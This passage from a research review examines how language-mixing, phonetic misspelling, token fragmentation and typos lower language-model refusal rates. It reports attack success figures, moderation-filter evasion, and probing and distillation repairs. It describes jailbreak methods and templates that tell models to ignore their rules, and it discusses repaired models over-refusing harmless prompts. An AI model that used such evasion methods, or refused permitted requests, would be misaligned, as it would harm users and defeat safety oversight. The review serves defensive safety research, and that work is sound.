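A follow-up experiment fits their explanation badly. They translated only the most toxic words in English questions, as ranked by an automatic toxicity score. If failing to detect these words caused the harmful answers, translating them should have been enough to produce such answers. With Bengali, mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 64% of fully mixed prompts, but to 28% with one toxic word translated and 18% with two, which is about its rate in plain English. With Spanish, the rates were 76%, 51% and 39%. Translating less toxic words gave an average rate of 64% to 65%, close to the 72% for full mixing.

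Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. That may be right, but the rate was already surprisingly high after they had replaced a single, fairly neutral word. They had also asked the model to answer in mixed language, which may itself have weakened refusal. They do not report a test of this in which the question stays entirely in English and only the answer has to be mixed.

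The study did not train a model to resist mixed prompts. It proposes translating high-risk words as a low-effort defence, because this produced fewer harmful answers than full mixing. But the experiment started from English questions, and a real defence would have to start from prompts that are already mixed. With the toxic words translated into Spanish, mistral-7B was about twice as likely to answer harmfully as it was with the original English question.

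### Smaller effects in more controlled tests

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* controlled the prompts more tightly. The researchers kept an English sentence frame and separately translated the words that make the request and the words that describe the harmful act. A judge model compared each prompt with the original, and the researchers discarded the 270 of 3,355 that had lost the original intent. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly all the prompts.

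Mistral Small 4 refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts in English and 73.7% in the arrangement where it refused least often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, translating the harmful part into Chinese lowered refusal by about 8 points on average, while translating the request words had no detectable effect. These drops are much smaller than those in the ten-language study. Even in this study, Gemini did not always understand the whole prompt. When asked to restate both parts of each prompt, it did so for only 70.4% of them.

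*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using a language other than English. It tested six models on 1,351 unsafe prompts, each in three versions, which were Bangla (Bengali) script, Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, and Bangla in Latin letters. On average, the models complied with 35.8% of the harmful requests in plain Bangla and 36.6% in the mixed version. The share of appropriate responses, which also counts useful answers to prompts that are merely offensive, fell from 78.3% to 77.0% with mixing but to 68.0% with romanisation.

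So mixing added very little when the model was already reading Bangla. The high rate in plain Bangla suggests that much of the danger in the ten-language study may have come from using a language other than English, and some from the Latin letters. The two studies' models and prompts differ too much to settle this. A single study comparing English, fully translated and mixed versions of the same questions would be more informative than either.

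Models may answer mixed-language prompts partly because they can understand them. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested models on ordinary reading and reasoning questions. Foreign nouns in English text lowered accuracy, for example from 70% to 66% for Llama 70B with Arabic nouns. Accuracy often rose when English nouns were put into text in other languages, and Mistral 7B went from 35% to 48% on Arabic questions. A harmful prompt that mixes Arabic with English may therefore be easier for a model to answer than the same prompt in Arabic, without being easier to recognise as harmful.

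### A model that users train further

Users can change an open model's safety behaviour by training it. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a team of volunteers tested Tiny Aya, an open multilingual model meant for communities to fine-tune locally. They generated harmful prompts in seven categories from recent news, mixing English with Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked the results. The volunteers then fine-tuned the model on harmful data to see how its responses changed.

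Before this training, Tiny Aya refused 66% of the mixed prompts. About 30% of its responses were what the team calls "confused", meaning that it replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent. A judge with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have rated the model 96% safe. GPT-4o, the judge in the ten-language study, also had only two labels, so the responses it labelled harmless may include some confused ones.

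After fine-tuning on English data, confused responses rose to about 44% or 45%. Refusals could therefore make up at most 56% of responses, a drop of at least ten points. Safety began to degrade with as few as 50 training examples, but the extent depended heavily on the training settings, so the experiment does not reliably show how fragile the model is.

A clinic that fine-tunes Tiny Aya for its patients' messages could change the model's safety even though the training data would be harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the effect varies with the model and the training language, and that small models change most. The clinic would therefore have to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, using messages that mix languages the way its patients do, and count confused replies separately.

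A model's failure to understand mixed-language prompts is also poor protection against harmful answers, because fine-tuning on local messages should make it better at reading them. Some of the prompts that used to confuse it will then get a refusal or a harmful answer, and Cohere Labs reports no way to predict which.

### Training on mixed-language examples

*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a survey for practitioners, recommends including harmful mixed-language prompts in safety training but does not test the idea. No one appears to have published a test of whether a chat assistant trained to refuse harmful mixed-language prompts also refuses them in a language pair absent from its training. The closest evidence comes from a filter for Bangla prompts and a chat model for Singlish.

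Kabir and colleagues trained the filter, a small model that sorts prompts into four levels of risk. They trained a separate version on each of the three written forms and a fourth on all three together. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, weights the four levels equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on Latin letters |
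|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on mixed text instead of plain Bangla raised the score on mixed prompts by almost ten points, but helped little with Bangla written in Latin letters. The version trained on all three forms did best throughout, but it also had three times as many training examples. It let through 1.0% of unsafe mixed prompts, compared with 35.2% for the multilingual filter PolyGuard.

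This result probably overstates how well the filter works. The same program mixed the languages in both the training and test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter handles the way people mix languages. The harmless prompts are also too easy. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are product complaints that the researchers turned into customer-service questions with templates. The filter classified all 576 correctly, but the untrained models also classified nearly all of them correctly.

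The closest case for a chat model is *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which studies Singlish. Singlish is an English creole with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so it is both a mixture and a language of its own. The researchers put real posts from Singaporean forums into prompt templates and had GPT-4o write refusals for the toxic ones. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

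Besides SFT and DPO, Lim and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. They had pairs of responses only for the harmful prompts, so DPO could not use the harmless ones, but KTO can use a harmless prompt with only one response.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% |
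| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether harmless prompts were used in training. Leaving them out made the model refuse about thirty times as many harmless requests. Anyone who adds mixed-language examples to safety training would probably need to include harmless ones, or the model might learn to treat language mixing as a reason to refuse. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the high refusal rates show that the model learned this kind of text, but not that it would refuse prompts in another creole.

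Some evidence from outside safety research suggests that training on one mix of languages can help with another. *OLA* (2026) used DPO on 1,079 English-Korean pairs to teach a model which language to reply in. The model's score on English prompts with Chinese words, which it had not seen in training, rose from 32% to 48%. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pretrained small models on text that mixed English, Dutch and Chinese, and found that the models represented sentences with the same meaning more similarly across languages. If refusal depends on such representations, mixed pretraining text might help it spread across languages, but neither study tested this.

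### How synthetic mixed text differs from what people write

Most researchers generate their mixed-language text because large labelled collections of natural examples are rare. The simplest method translates a sentence, matches its words with those of the original and swaps some of them. For example, "I will send the report tomorrow" is "Enviaré el informe mañana" in Spanish. Swapping two matched words can give "I will enviaré the informe tomorrow", which marks the future twice because "enviaré" already means "I will send". A bilingual person might more naturally write "I'll send the informe mañana".

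Some methods try to prevent such errors by allowing swaps only where the grammar of both languages permits them. Others use a language model to mix the languages. Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each sentence with gaps and then fill the gaps with words from the other language. GPT-4o ranked the results above word-matched text for every language they tried, though bilingual readers might judge differently. Gupta and colleagues advise filtering generated text, and cite translation research in which a smaller, filtered set worked better than the full one.

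Kabir and colleagues used word matching to replace about 40% of the words in each prompt and did not check the results by hand. In one of their harmless examples, a customer asks in Bangla how to get help from a seller, but the program replaces the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for", so the sentence no longer says what the customer wants. A harmful prompt that loses its key word this way keeps its "unsafe" label, so a model that calls it safe is marked wrong. Training a filter on such prompts would teach it to flag nonsense.

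Swapping in foreign words spreads them too evenly, even when the swaps contain no errors. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) measured how much Latin script appeared in Bangla prompts that people had written or reviewed. The median was 18.1% in institutional language, which borrows English technical terms, and 2.9% in formal journalism. A generator that replaces 40% of the words in every setting produces text that may be rare in either of these. Kabir and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which synthetic mixed text was less useful for training than real mixed text.

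Mixed prompts written by people can still get past a filter. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants wrote prompts for image generators, and the researchers translated the non-English parts into English for comparison. For 2.13% of the prompts, the ShieldGemma filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. The filter flagged fewer than 10% of all prompts in either form, so it missed at least a fifth of those it had flagged in English.

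## Hindi-English prompts spelt by sound

People who mix Hindi and English in a message often also spell words by sound, writing "dezain" for "design". *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) tests whether such spellings weaken refusal more than mixing languages alone does. The first version, posted in May 2025, ended with the call for generalisable alignment mentioned earlier. A later revision adds internal measurements of one model and a training method that restores much of its refusal.

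### Three versions of every prompt

Aswal and Jaiswal took 20 harmful questions from each of 23 categories in three published datasets, 460 in all. They rewrote each question as a hypothetical scenario in English, then made a mixed version in which the grammar and many of the words were Hindi, written in Latin letters. For the third version, they respelt sensitive words by hand so that they sounded the same. This changed four or five tokens in an average prompt, about 11% of the prompt.

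They sent all three versions to four small models from 2024, at six temperatures. They also repeated the test with four jailbreak templates, which are standard wrappers that tell a model to ignore its rules. That makes 165,600 responses. (The paper gives a total of 41,400, which is the number for one model.)

GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, judged whether each response, including its own, was harmful. Human annotators labelled samples from two of the 60 combinations of model, template and prompt version, and their labels agreed well with GPT-4o-mini's (correlations of 0.86 and 0.80).

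The judge also decided whether each response addressed the question. Aswal and Jaiswal needed this because a model that misreads a misspelt prompt may write something harmful about another subject. They calculated

relevance = relevant responses / (relevant responses + irrelevant responses)

Refusals appear in neither part of the fraction. These are the results without a jailbreak template:

| Model | ASR, English | ASR, mixed | ASR, mixed and phonetic | Relevance, English | Relevance, mixed | Relevance, mixed and phonetic |
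|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 98% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

Language mixing and phonetic spelling each added about 28 points for Llama, while for GPT-4o-mini, phonetic spelling added more than mixing. Both models clearly interpreted most of these prompts correctly, though researchers disagree about how well models process romanised text in general. The increases are unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap and attack success depended much more on the prompt than on the temperature.

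Gemma's attack success rate fell by 10 points and Mistral's by 6 when Aswal and Jaiswal added phonetic spelling to the mixed Hindi-English prompts, and both models' answers became much less relevant. These models seem to have had more trouble understanding the misspelt words. Mistral's rate also had less room to rise, since it already answered two thirds of the harmful questions in plain English.

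The phonetic spelling itself raised success rates in only two of the four models, so Aswal and Jaiswal's conclusion that the weakness is architectural is too broad. They base it on success rates rising from English to the phonetic version in all four models, but Mistral's rise was 0.4 points, well within chance, and Gemma's came entirely from mixing the languages.

### Comparisons missing from the design

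The experiment has no English version with phonetic spelling alone, so it can't show whether spellings like "dezain" weaken refusal when no Hindi surrounds them. It also has no version entirely in Hindi. The mixed version adds Hindi and romanised words to the English prompts at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. The BanglaShield tests described earlier found that romanisation did more damage than mixing.

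The hypothetical framing also affects the success rate. Aswal and Jaiswal rebuilt the 2024 attack that combines up to ten languages in one prompt, once from the original questions and once from the hypothetical ones. Against Llama, the attack succeeded 15% of the time with the original questions and 31% with the hypothetical ones. So 63% is not a good estimate of how often Llama would answer a direct harmful question with a few phonetic spellings.

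In the same comparison, the models followed prompts in two languages much better than prompts in ten. With the hypothetical framing, 43% of Llama's answers to the ten-language prompts were relevant, compared with 95% of its answers to the phonetic Hindi-English prompts. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 56% and 99%.

Jailbreak templates made GPT-4o-mini and Llama safer on the phonetic prompts. With a template added, the highest success rate was 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 21% for Llama, far below the rates without one. Both models had probably learned to refuse the templates themselves, which the researchers left in standard English. Phonetic spelling therefore hides some of the words that would normally trigger a refusal, but the model can still refuse if the prompt contains another trigger.

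### Filters and images

OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 61% of the English prompts but 7.39% of the phonetic ones. Aswal and Jaiswal give no figure for the correctly spelt mixed prompts, so it is unknown how much of this drop comes from spelling. The drop is much larger than the effect of mixing languages in *Going PLACES*, but participants in that study did not systematically misspell the sensitive words.

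Some filters look for strange text instead of harmful text. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict, and block whatever exceeds a threshold. To test this approach, Aswal and Jaiswal had a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini rewrite 460 harmless prompts in two of the same forms, English and mixed with phonetic spelling. The average perplexities, measured with the older model GPT-2, were:

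| Prompts | English | Mixed and phonetic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 23 | 420 |
| Harmless | 26 | 440 |

A threshold low enough to block the harmful phonetic prompts would also block nearly everyone who types this way for ordinary reasons. GPT-2 learned mostly from English, so much of the increase probably comes from the Hindi words rather than the misspellings.

In a test of image generators with 110 prompts, the average attack success rate across five categories of harm rose from 22% in English to 67% with phonetic spelling for GPT-4o-mini, and from 43% to 67% for Google's Nano Banana Pro. It fell from 32% to 26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, which Google's content filter may have helped to protect. The filter blocked 39 of the English prompts and 53 of the phonetic ones, while the model's own refusals dropped from 34 to 23. In the text test, another company's filter missed most of the phonetic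 prompts.

### Following a prompt through the layers

Llama-3-8B processes a prompt in 32 layers. Layer 0 holds the vectors that the model looks up for the prompt's tokens, and each later layer updates them. Aswal and Jaiswal wanted to find the layer at which the vectors for a phonetic prompt stop resembling those for its English equivalent.

They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on hidden states. At each layer, a probe computes

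score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. A positive score means "harmful" and a negative one "harmless". The researchers trained each probe on English prompts only, then applied it without changes to the phonetic ones. If it still works, the model is representing the difference between harmful and harmless in much the same way for both.

In layers 7 to 17, the English probes classified about 99% of the phonetic prompts correctly. Accuracy then declined, and in layers 24 to 32 it was no better than guessing. By layer 7 the model has evidently combined the fragments of the misspelt words into something close to the English meaning, but its representations of the two versions become less similar in later layers.

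The later layers may still separate harmful phonetic prompts from harmless ones even when the English probe's accuracy is at chance. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with harmful English prompts at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (−2, 0), so the trained probe uses only the first number. If harmful phonetic prompts sit at (0, 2) and harmless ones at (0, −2), the probe gives them all a score of zero. The two groups are perfectly separate, but along a direction the probe does not measure. If the model's refusal depends on the English direction, the model will also fail to refuse the harmful phonetic prompts.

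An accuracy of 99% also doesn't establish that the model represents harmfulness as such, because a probe can use any feature that differs between the two groups of prompts, such as topic or style. To find out whether the late layers cause the failures, the researchers had to change those layers and measure the effect on refusal.

### Training the later layers to match English

Aswal and Jaiswal froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama, which means that training could not change them. They then trained layers 18 to 32 on pairs of prompts, each consisting of an English version and a phonetic one. The training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

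L = α × L_align + β × L_distill

The first part pulls the hidden states of the two versions together. It uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

L_align = 1 − cos( h_English, h_phonetic )

The second part is a distillation loss. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, t, after each version of the prompt:

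L_distill = Σ p_English(t) × log( p_English(t) / p_phonetic(t) )

This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The model's own behaviour in English is the training target, so nobody has to write refusals for the phonetic prompts.

As an invented example, suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after the English prompt and 0.3 and 0.7 after the phonetic prompt, which gives a loss of 0.79. If training moves the phonetic probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss drops to 0.04. In the actual training, the researchers first flattened both sets of probabilities with a temperature of 2, which gives less likely tokens more influence on the loss. This would turn 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

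They also trained versions with only one of the two losses:

| Training of layers 18 to 32 | ASR on phonetic prompts | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Cosine loss only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Distillation loss only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both losses | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The starting success rate of 0.46 is lower than the 0.63 in the main test, so only comparisons within this table are reliable. With both losses, the success rate fell by about half and relevance hardly changed. Distillation alone did slightly better on safety and slightly worse on relevance, but Aswal and Jaiswal give no margins of error for these differences.

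The cosine loss made the English probes work again on phonetic prompts in the late layers, but the model still answered most of the harmful prompts it had answered before, and more than half of its answers were no longer relevant. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that the training made the two hidden states similar in ways that the refusal mechanism does not use. In the two-number example, this would be like adding a third number that is the same for both versions and leaving the first two unchanged.

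The distillation loss restored refusal and probe accuracy, although it never compares hidden states. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the divergence in late layers explains the unsafe answers. It is good evidence that changing those layers can restore refusal. But the cosine result shows that a model can pass the probe test and still answer harmful prompts, so the probes cannot be measuring the whole cause.

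Aswal and Jaiswal also say the repair works without retraining the model to refuse, which is true only in a narrow sense. Llama refuses most of the harmful English prompts, so training it to match its English output largely means training it to refuse the phonetic versions. If Llama answers a harmful question in English, the method also trains it to answer the phonetic version. Other distillation methods that carry English refusals into other languages have the same weakness.

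### How far the tokeniser is to blame

Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenisation the root cause of the unsafe answers. They argue that when a sensitive word is spelt phonetically, the tokeniser splits it into harmless fragments that have little influence on the response, so the model doesn't refuse.

Part of their evidence is an attribution analysis like the one in the ten-language study. In their example, the sensitive words strongly influence a safe response when the prompt is in English but lose that influence in the phonetic version. However, the phonetic version misspells only one word. It translates another sensitive word into ordinary Hindi, along with harmless words such as "specific" ("vishisht") and "purpose" ("uddeshy"). Some of the lost influence must therefore come from translation. Banerjee and colleagues also found that harmful words lost influence in mixed prompts with standard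 spelling.

This example also raises a doubt about the main result. If many of the phonetic prompts contain more Hindi than the mixed ones, some of Llama's rise from 34% to 63% comes from the extra Hindi. A second example in the paper changes only the spelling, so the phonetic prompts evidently include both kinds, but the paper doesn't give a separate rate for each.

A cleaner way to study tokenisation is to leave the text alone and change only where the tokeniser cuts it. The word "design" can enter a model as one token or as "de" and "sign", with the same six letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with 20 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in English. They gave each model randomly chosen cuts and measured how much of its normal score it kept:

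| Model | Random cuts | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting text into unusual tokens does some damage, but models can still understand much of it. Their ability to respond properly comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave such text to models that had only been pretrained, the models seemed to treat it as misspelt and imitated the mistakes until their output became nonsense. After fine-tuning, the models gave fluent answers.

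Developers often teach models to refuse in the same stage of training that teaches them to follow instructions. Instruction-following appears to carry over quite well to oddly divided text, but Aswal and Jaiswal's results suggest that refusal carries over less well. This may be because almost every fine-tuning example teaches a model to respond to instructions, while only some teach it to refuse. Zheng and colleagues did not measure refusal, so this is a guess.

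The results are worse outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the exercise with six kinds of task in 27 languages. Cutting words into tokens at random lowered scores by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Scores tended to fall most in languages whose words the tokeniser already divides into many pieces. A prompt that mixes languages may therefore be more fragile than an English one even without misspellings.

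Ghosh and Jyothi cite direct evidence, from work in English, that changing only how a prompt is divided into tokens can defeat refusal. The researchers left the text of harmful requests unchanged, searched for unusual ways to divide it, and got past the models' safety training. But because they searched for the most damaging divisions, their results are weak evidence about the divisions that ordinary phonetic spelling produces.

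The probes and the repair suggest that much of the problem arises in the later layers rather than in the tokeniser. By layer 7, Llama already distinguishes harmful from harmless phonetic prompts, despite receiving them in fragments. The repair then removes about half of the unsafe answers without changing the tokeniser or the layers that assemble the fragments. Aswal and Jaiswal proposed a more robust tokeniser in the first version of their paper, but their later experiment shows that much of the problem can be fixed without one.

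*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about where refusal fails. The researchers used an optimisation program to alter characters so that safety-related words would break into pieces, and tested five families of small open models. On 80% to 100% of the harmful prompts that a model had refused, the altered prompt led to a response whose first token no longer began a refusal. Of these responses, 48% were harmful, so counting every missing refusal as a failure would have roughly doubled the apparent failure rate.

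They then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the outcome. The disrupted signal was in roughly the last 30% of the layers, or about the last ten in a 32-layer model. This is close to the region where Aswal and Jaiswal's probes stopped working. The agreement between two quite different methods makes this location more credible than either result would alone.

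Given the evidence, fragmentation probably starts the failure and the later layers complete it, because safety training never taught the model to connect these inputs with refusal. Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. Calling the tokeniser the root cause is therefore misleading. A better tokeniser might help, but a model that used one could still fail on correctly spelt Hindi words that its safety training had left out.

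A direct test would be to split Aswal and Jaiswal's correctly spelt mixed prompts at random into as many tokens as the phonetic versions have, then count the refusals. If the attack success rate on Llama stayed near 34%, the unfamiliar spelling would be responsible. If it rose to near 63%, the extra splits would be enough to explain the failure.

### What happens to harmless prompts

Aswal and Jaiswal do not report how often the repaired model refuses harmless prompts. This is the most serious gap in the study, because the model may have become safer partly by refusing any prompt that contains a phonetic spelling.

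The researchers' relevance figure doesn't measure over-refusal, because it covers only responses to harmful prompts and leaves out refusals. If the repaired model refused every harmless Hinglish question, its relevance would still be 0.91. The researchers could have measured over-refusal by running Llama, before and after the repair, on the 460 harmless prompts they had already rewritten for the perplexity test.

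In principle, distillation should prevent wrongful refusals of harmless prompts better than training on refusals alone. If the model answers a harmless question in English, the loss penalises it for refusing the phonetic version. If a refusal has a probability of 0.02 after the English prompt and 0.5 after the phonetic one, the loss in the two-token example would be about 0.6, nearly as large as for the harmful prompt that the model wrongly answered. But this works only if the training pairs include harmless prompts, preferably ones that contain sensitive-looking words.

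Li and colleagues' results show that over-refusal is a real risk. They trained 55 versions of their models to try to restore refusal on fragmented prompts. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate in three of the five model families, but it did so by making the models refuse harmless prompts more often as well. None of their DPO set-ups gave stable results across random seeds and sets of training prompts.

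Li and colleagues conclude that fragmented examples are necessary but not sufficient, at least when training with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The claim that they are necessary is hard to reconcile with the results of Ghosh and Jyothi, who also used LoRA. They found that fine-tuning models on English text alone, divided in many different ways, made the models more robust in other languages. However, their tests measured correct answers on ordinary tasks, and refusal may not follow the same pattern. None of these studies tested whether training on ordinary text divided in different ways can restore refusal in mixed-language prompts.

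### One language pair and one repaired model

Aswal and Jaiswal used only prompts that mix Hindi with English, and they repaired only Llama-3-8B, a model from April 2024. Even after the repair, it gave a harmful answer to roughly one phonetic prompt in five. Their text results are not evidence about the much stronger assistants of 2026. Nano Banana Pro, an image generator and the newest model they tested, still became less safe with phonetic spelling.

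The repair needs two versions of every training prompt, one in English and one in the form the model should learn to handle. If it works only for the language pairs and spellings in the training set, it has the same problem of scale as other safety data. The most useful next experiment would train Llama on Hindi-English pairs and test it on phonetic spellings in another mix, such as Tamil and English, with both harmful and harmless prompts. The repair may carry over if the frozen middle layers also bring misspelt Tamil close to its English meaning, because the retrained late layers could then treat it in the same way as Hindi.

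The spellings need more variety. The researchers chose sensitive words and respelt them by hand. A person typing quickly is as likely to misspell "tomorrow" as a dangerous word, and may spell the same word two ways in one message.

Existing benchmarks help only a little with this. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on instructions that mix English with four romanised Indian languages, and includes a toxicity task intended for studying refusal. But its prompts were generated through a controlled process, which may under-represent varying phonetic spellings and words that combine two languages, and only four annotators checked them. A convincing test of the repair would need prompts from people who normally write this way, with their spellings unchanged.

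## Ordinary typing errors

Typing errors are accidents, unlike the phonetic spellings in the Hindi-English tests. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, explain that linguists distinguish mistakes caused by tiredness or carelessness from errors caused by not knowing the standard form. Sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation", because many writers depart from the standard on purpose, for example to show where they come from.

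Typos and phonetic misspellings also produce different text. "Desgin" is one swap away from "design", while "dezain" differs from it in three letters. Typos can fall on any word, not just the sensitive ones, so the Hindi-English results are weak evidence of whether a model still refuses when a prompt contains ordinary typos.

### How MulTypo imitates a typist

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that adds realistic typos to text in 12 languages. It uses the keyboard layout of each language, so the letter t may turn into y on an English keyboard and into z on a German one. It makes four types of error:

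| Type | What happens | "garden" becomes | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A neighbouring key replaces the right one | gardem | 28.25% |
| Insertion | An extra letter slips in | gartden | 15.25% |
| Deletion | A letter goes missing | garen | 28.25% |
| Transposition | Two adjacent letters change places | gardne | 28.25% |

MulTypo swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands, because these swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It would never turn "garden" into "gadren", since the left hand types both r and d. It picks long words more often than short ones and never changes a word's first letter or a number.

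The researchers asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. On average, English readers said yes for 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and about 5 of the 15 sentences whose typos were generated without regard to keyboard layout. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

The program imitates only physical keyboards, so it leaves out touchscreens and autocorrect. It also can't handle Chinese, which people usually type by entering the sound and then choosing from a list of characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers errors from this kind of typing in Japanese, again by measuring how many questions models answer correctly.

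### Typos and ability

Zhao and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering multiple-choice questions about a text or general knowledge, solving maths problems, and translating. None of these tasks measures safety, so the results show how well models perform despite typos but not whether they refuse harmful requests.

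Maths suffered most. The instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from a score of about 48 to 33 with four typos per ten words. Judging sentence pairs held up far better, and Qwen's score barely changed with one typo per ten words. Averaged over all tasks, that lighter rate cost the instruction-tuned models these shares of their normal scores:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
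| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models handled typing errors better in two of the three model families. The effect also varied by language. Gemma's score fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian but only 1.5% in German. Its English score rose by 2%, which suggests that differences of a few points here mean little.

Much larger models also lose accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with a neighbouring one in a tenth of the words. GPT-5.4's average score on four English tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% when it reasoned at length before answering. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the typos could also change numbers, such as 18 to 81, which makes a maths problem impossible to solve correctly.

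Recognising a harmful request is probably more like judging a pair of sentences than solving a maths problem, so these results give some reason to expect that models will still refuse harmful requests containing a few typos. That reason is weak, because Llama understood nearly all of the phonetic Hindi-English prompts and still answered most of the harmful ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of refusal with the kind of typo MulTypo makes, although the package is public and anyone could run it on existing sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

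### One refusal does not settle the next

The closest evidence on refusal comes from small changes in wording, none of which were typos. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 harmful prompts that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused and wrote 25 variants of every prompt, for example by making the request hypothetical or changing the level of detail. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. However, at least one variant got a full or partial answer for 27.7% of the base prompts with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1.

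Those numbers are less contradictory than they look, because small failure rates add up over repeated tries. If a model refuses each variant with a probability of 0.94, and the outcomes are independent, then

P(at least one failure in ten) = 1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

So someone who tried ten variants would get past the refusal 46% of the time. With 25 variants and the refusal rates Heverin measured, the same formula predicts at least one failure for 67% of prompts with GPT-4o and 74% with GPT-4.1. The actual shares were less than half of those predicted.

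The formula's estimate is too high because variants of one prompt are not independent. They all ask for the same thing, and the request affected the outcome much more than its wording did. No variant of a request for malware code succeeded, while requests for ransom notes succeeded 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1. All 71 successes with GPT-4o came from 18 of its 65 prompts.

To illustrate this clustering with invented numbers, suppose that 70 out of 100 prompts never fail and the other 30 fail on a fifth of their variants. The model still refuses 94% of all variants. Ten tries now succeed at least once for only about 27% of the prompts, but for each of the 30 weak ones the chance is 89%. A developer would want to find those 30, but an average refusal rate doesn't identify them.

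Typos are probably even less independent than rewordings, since many fall on words like "tomorrow" that don't affect refusal. Heverin calls the study exploratory, and its failure rates call for some caution. Some variants asked for a more general or narrower description, so answering them may have been less harmful than answering the original. The study also didn't send the same prompt unchanged 25 times as a control for chance.

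Models also sometimes refuse a harmless request in one phrasing and accept it in another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) found this using 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases.

### Adding typing noise to training data

The obvious remedy is to add misspelt prompts to the training data with the same labels as the originals. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for a small safety filter that reads Russian and English. They altered almost 39,000 of its 464,000 training examples in eight ways. They included harmless examples so that the filter wouldn't learn to treat odd text as dangerous.

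Most of their alterations imitate deliberate disguise, but one is a common accident. A Russian speaker who forgets to switch the keyboard from English types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"). The released filter made these errors on Russian requests:

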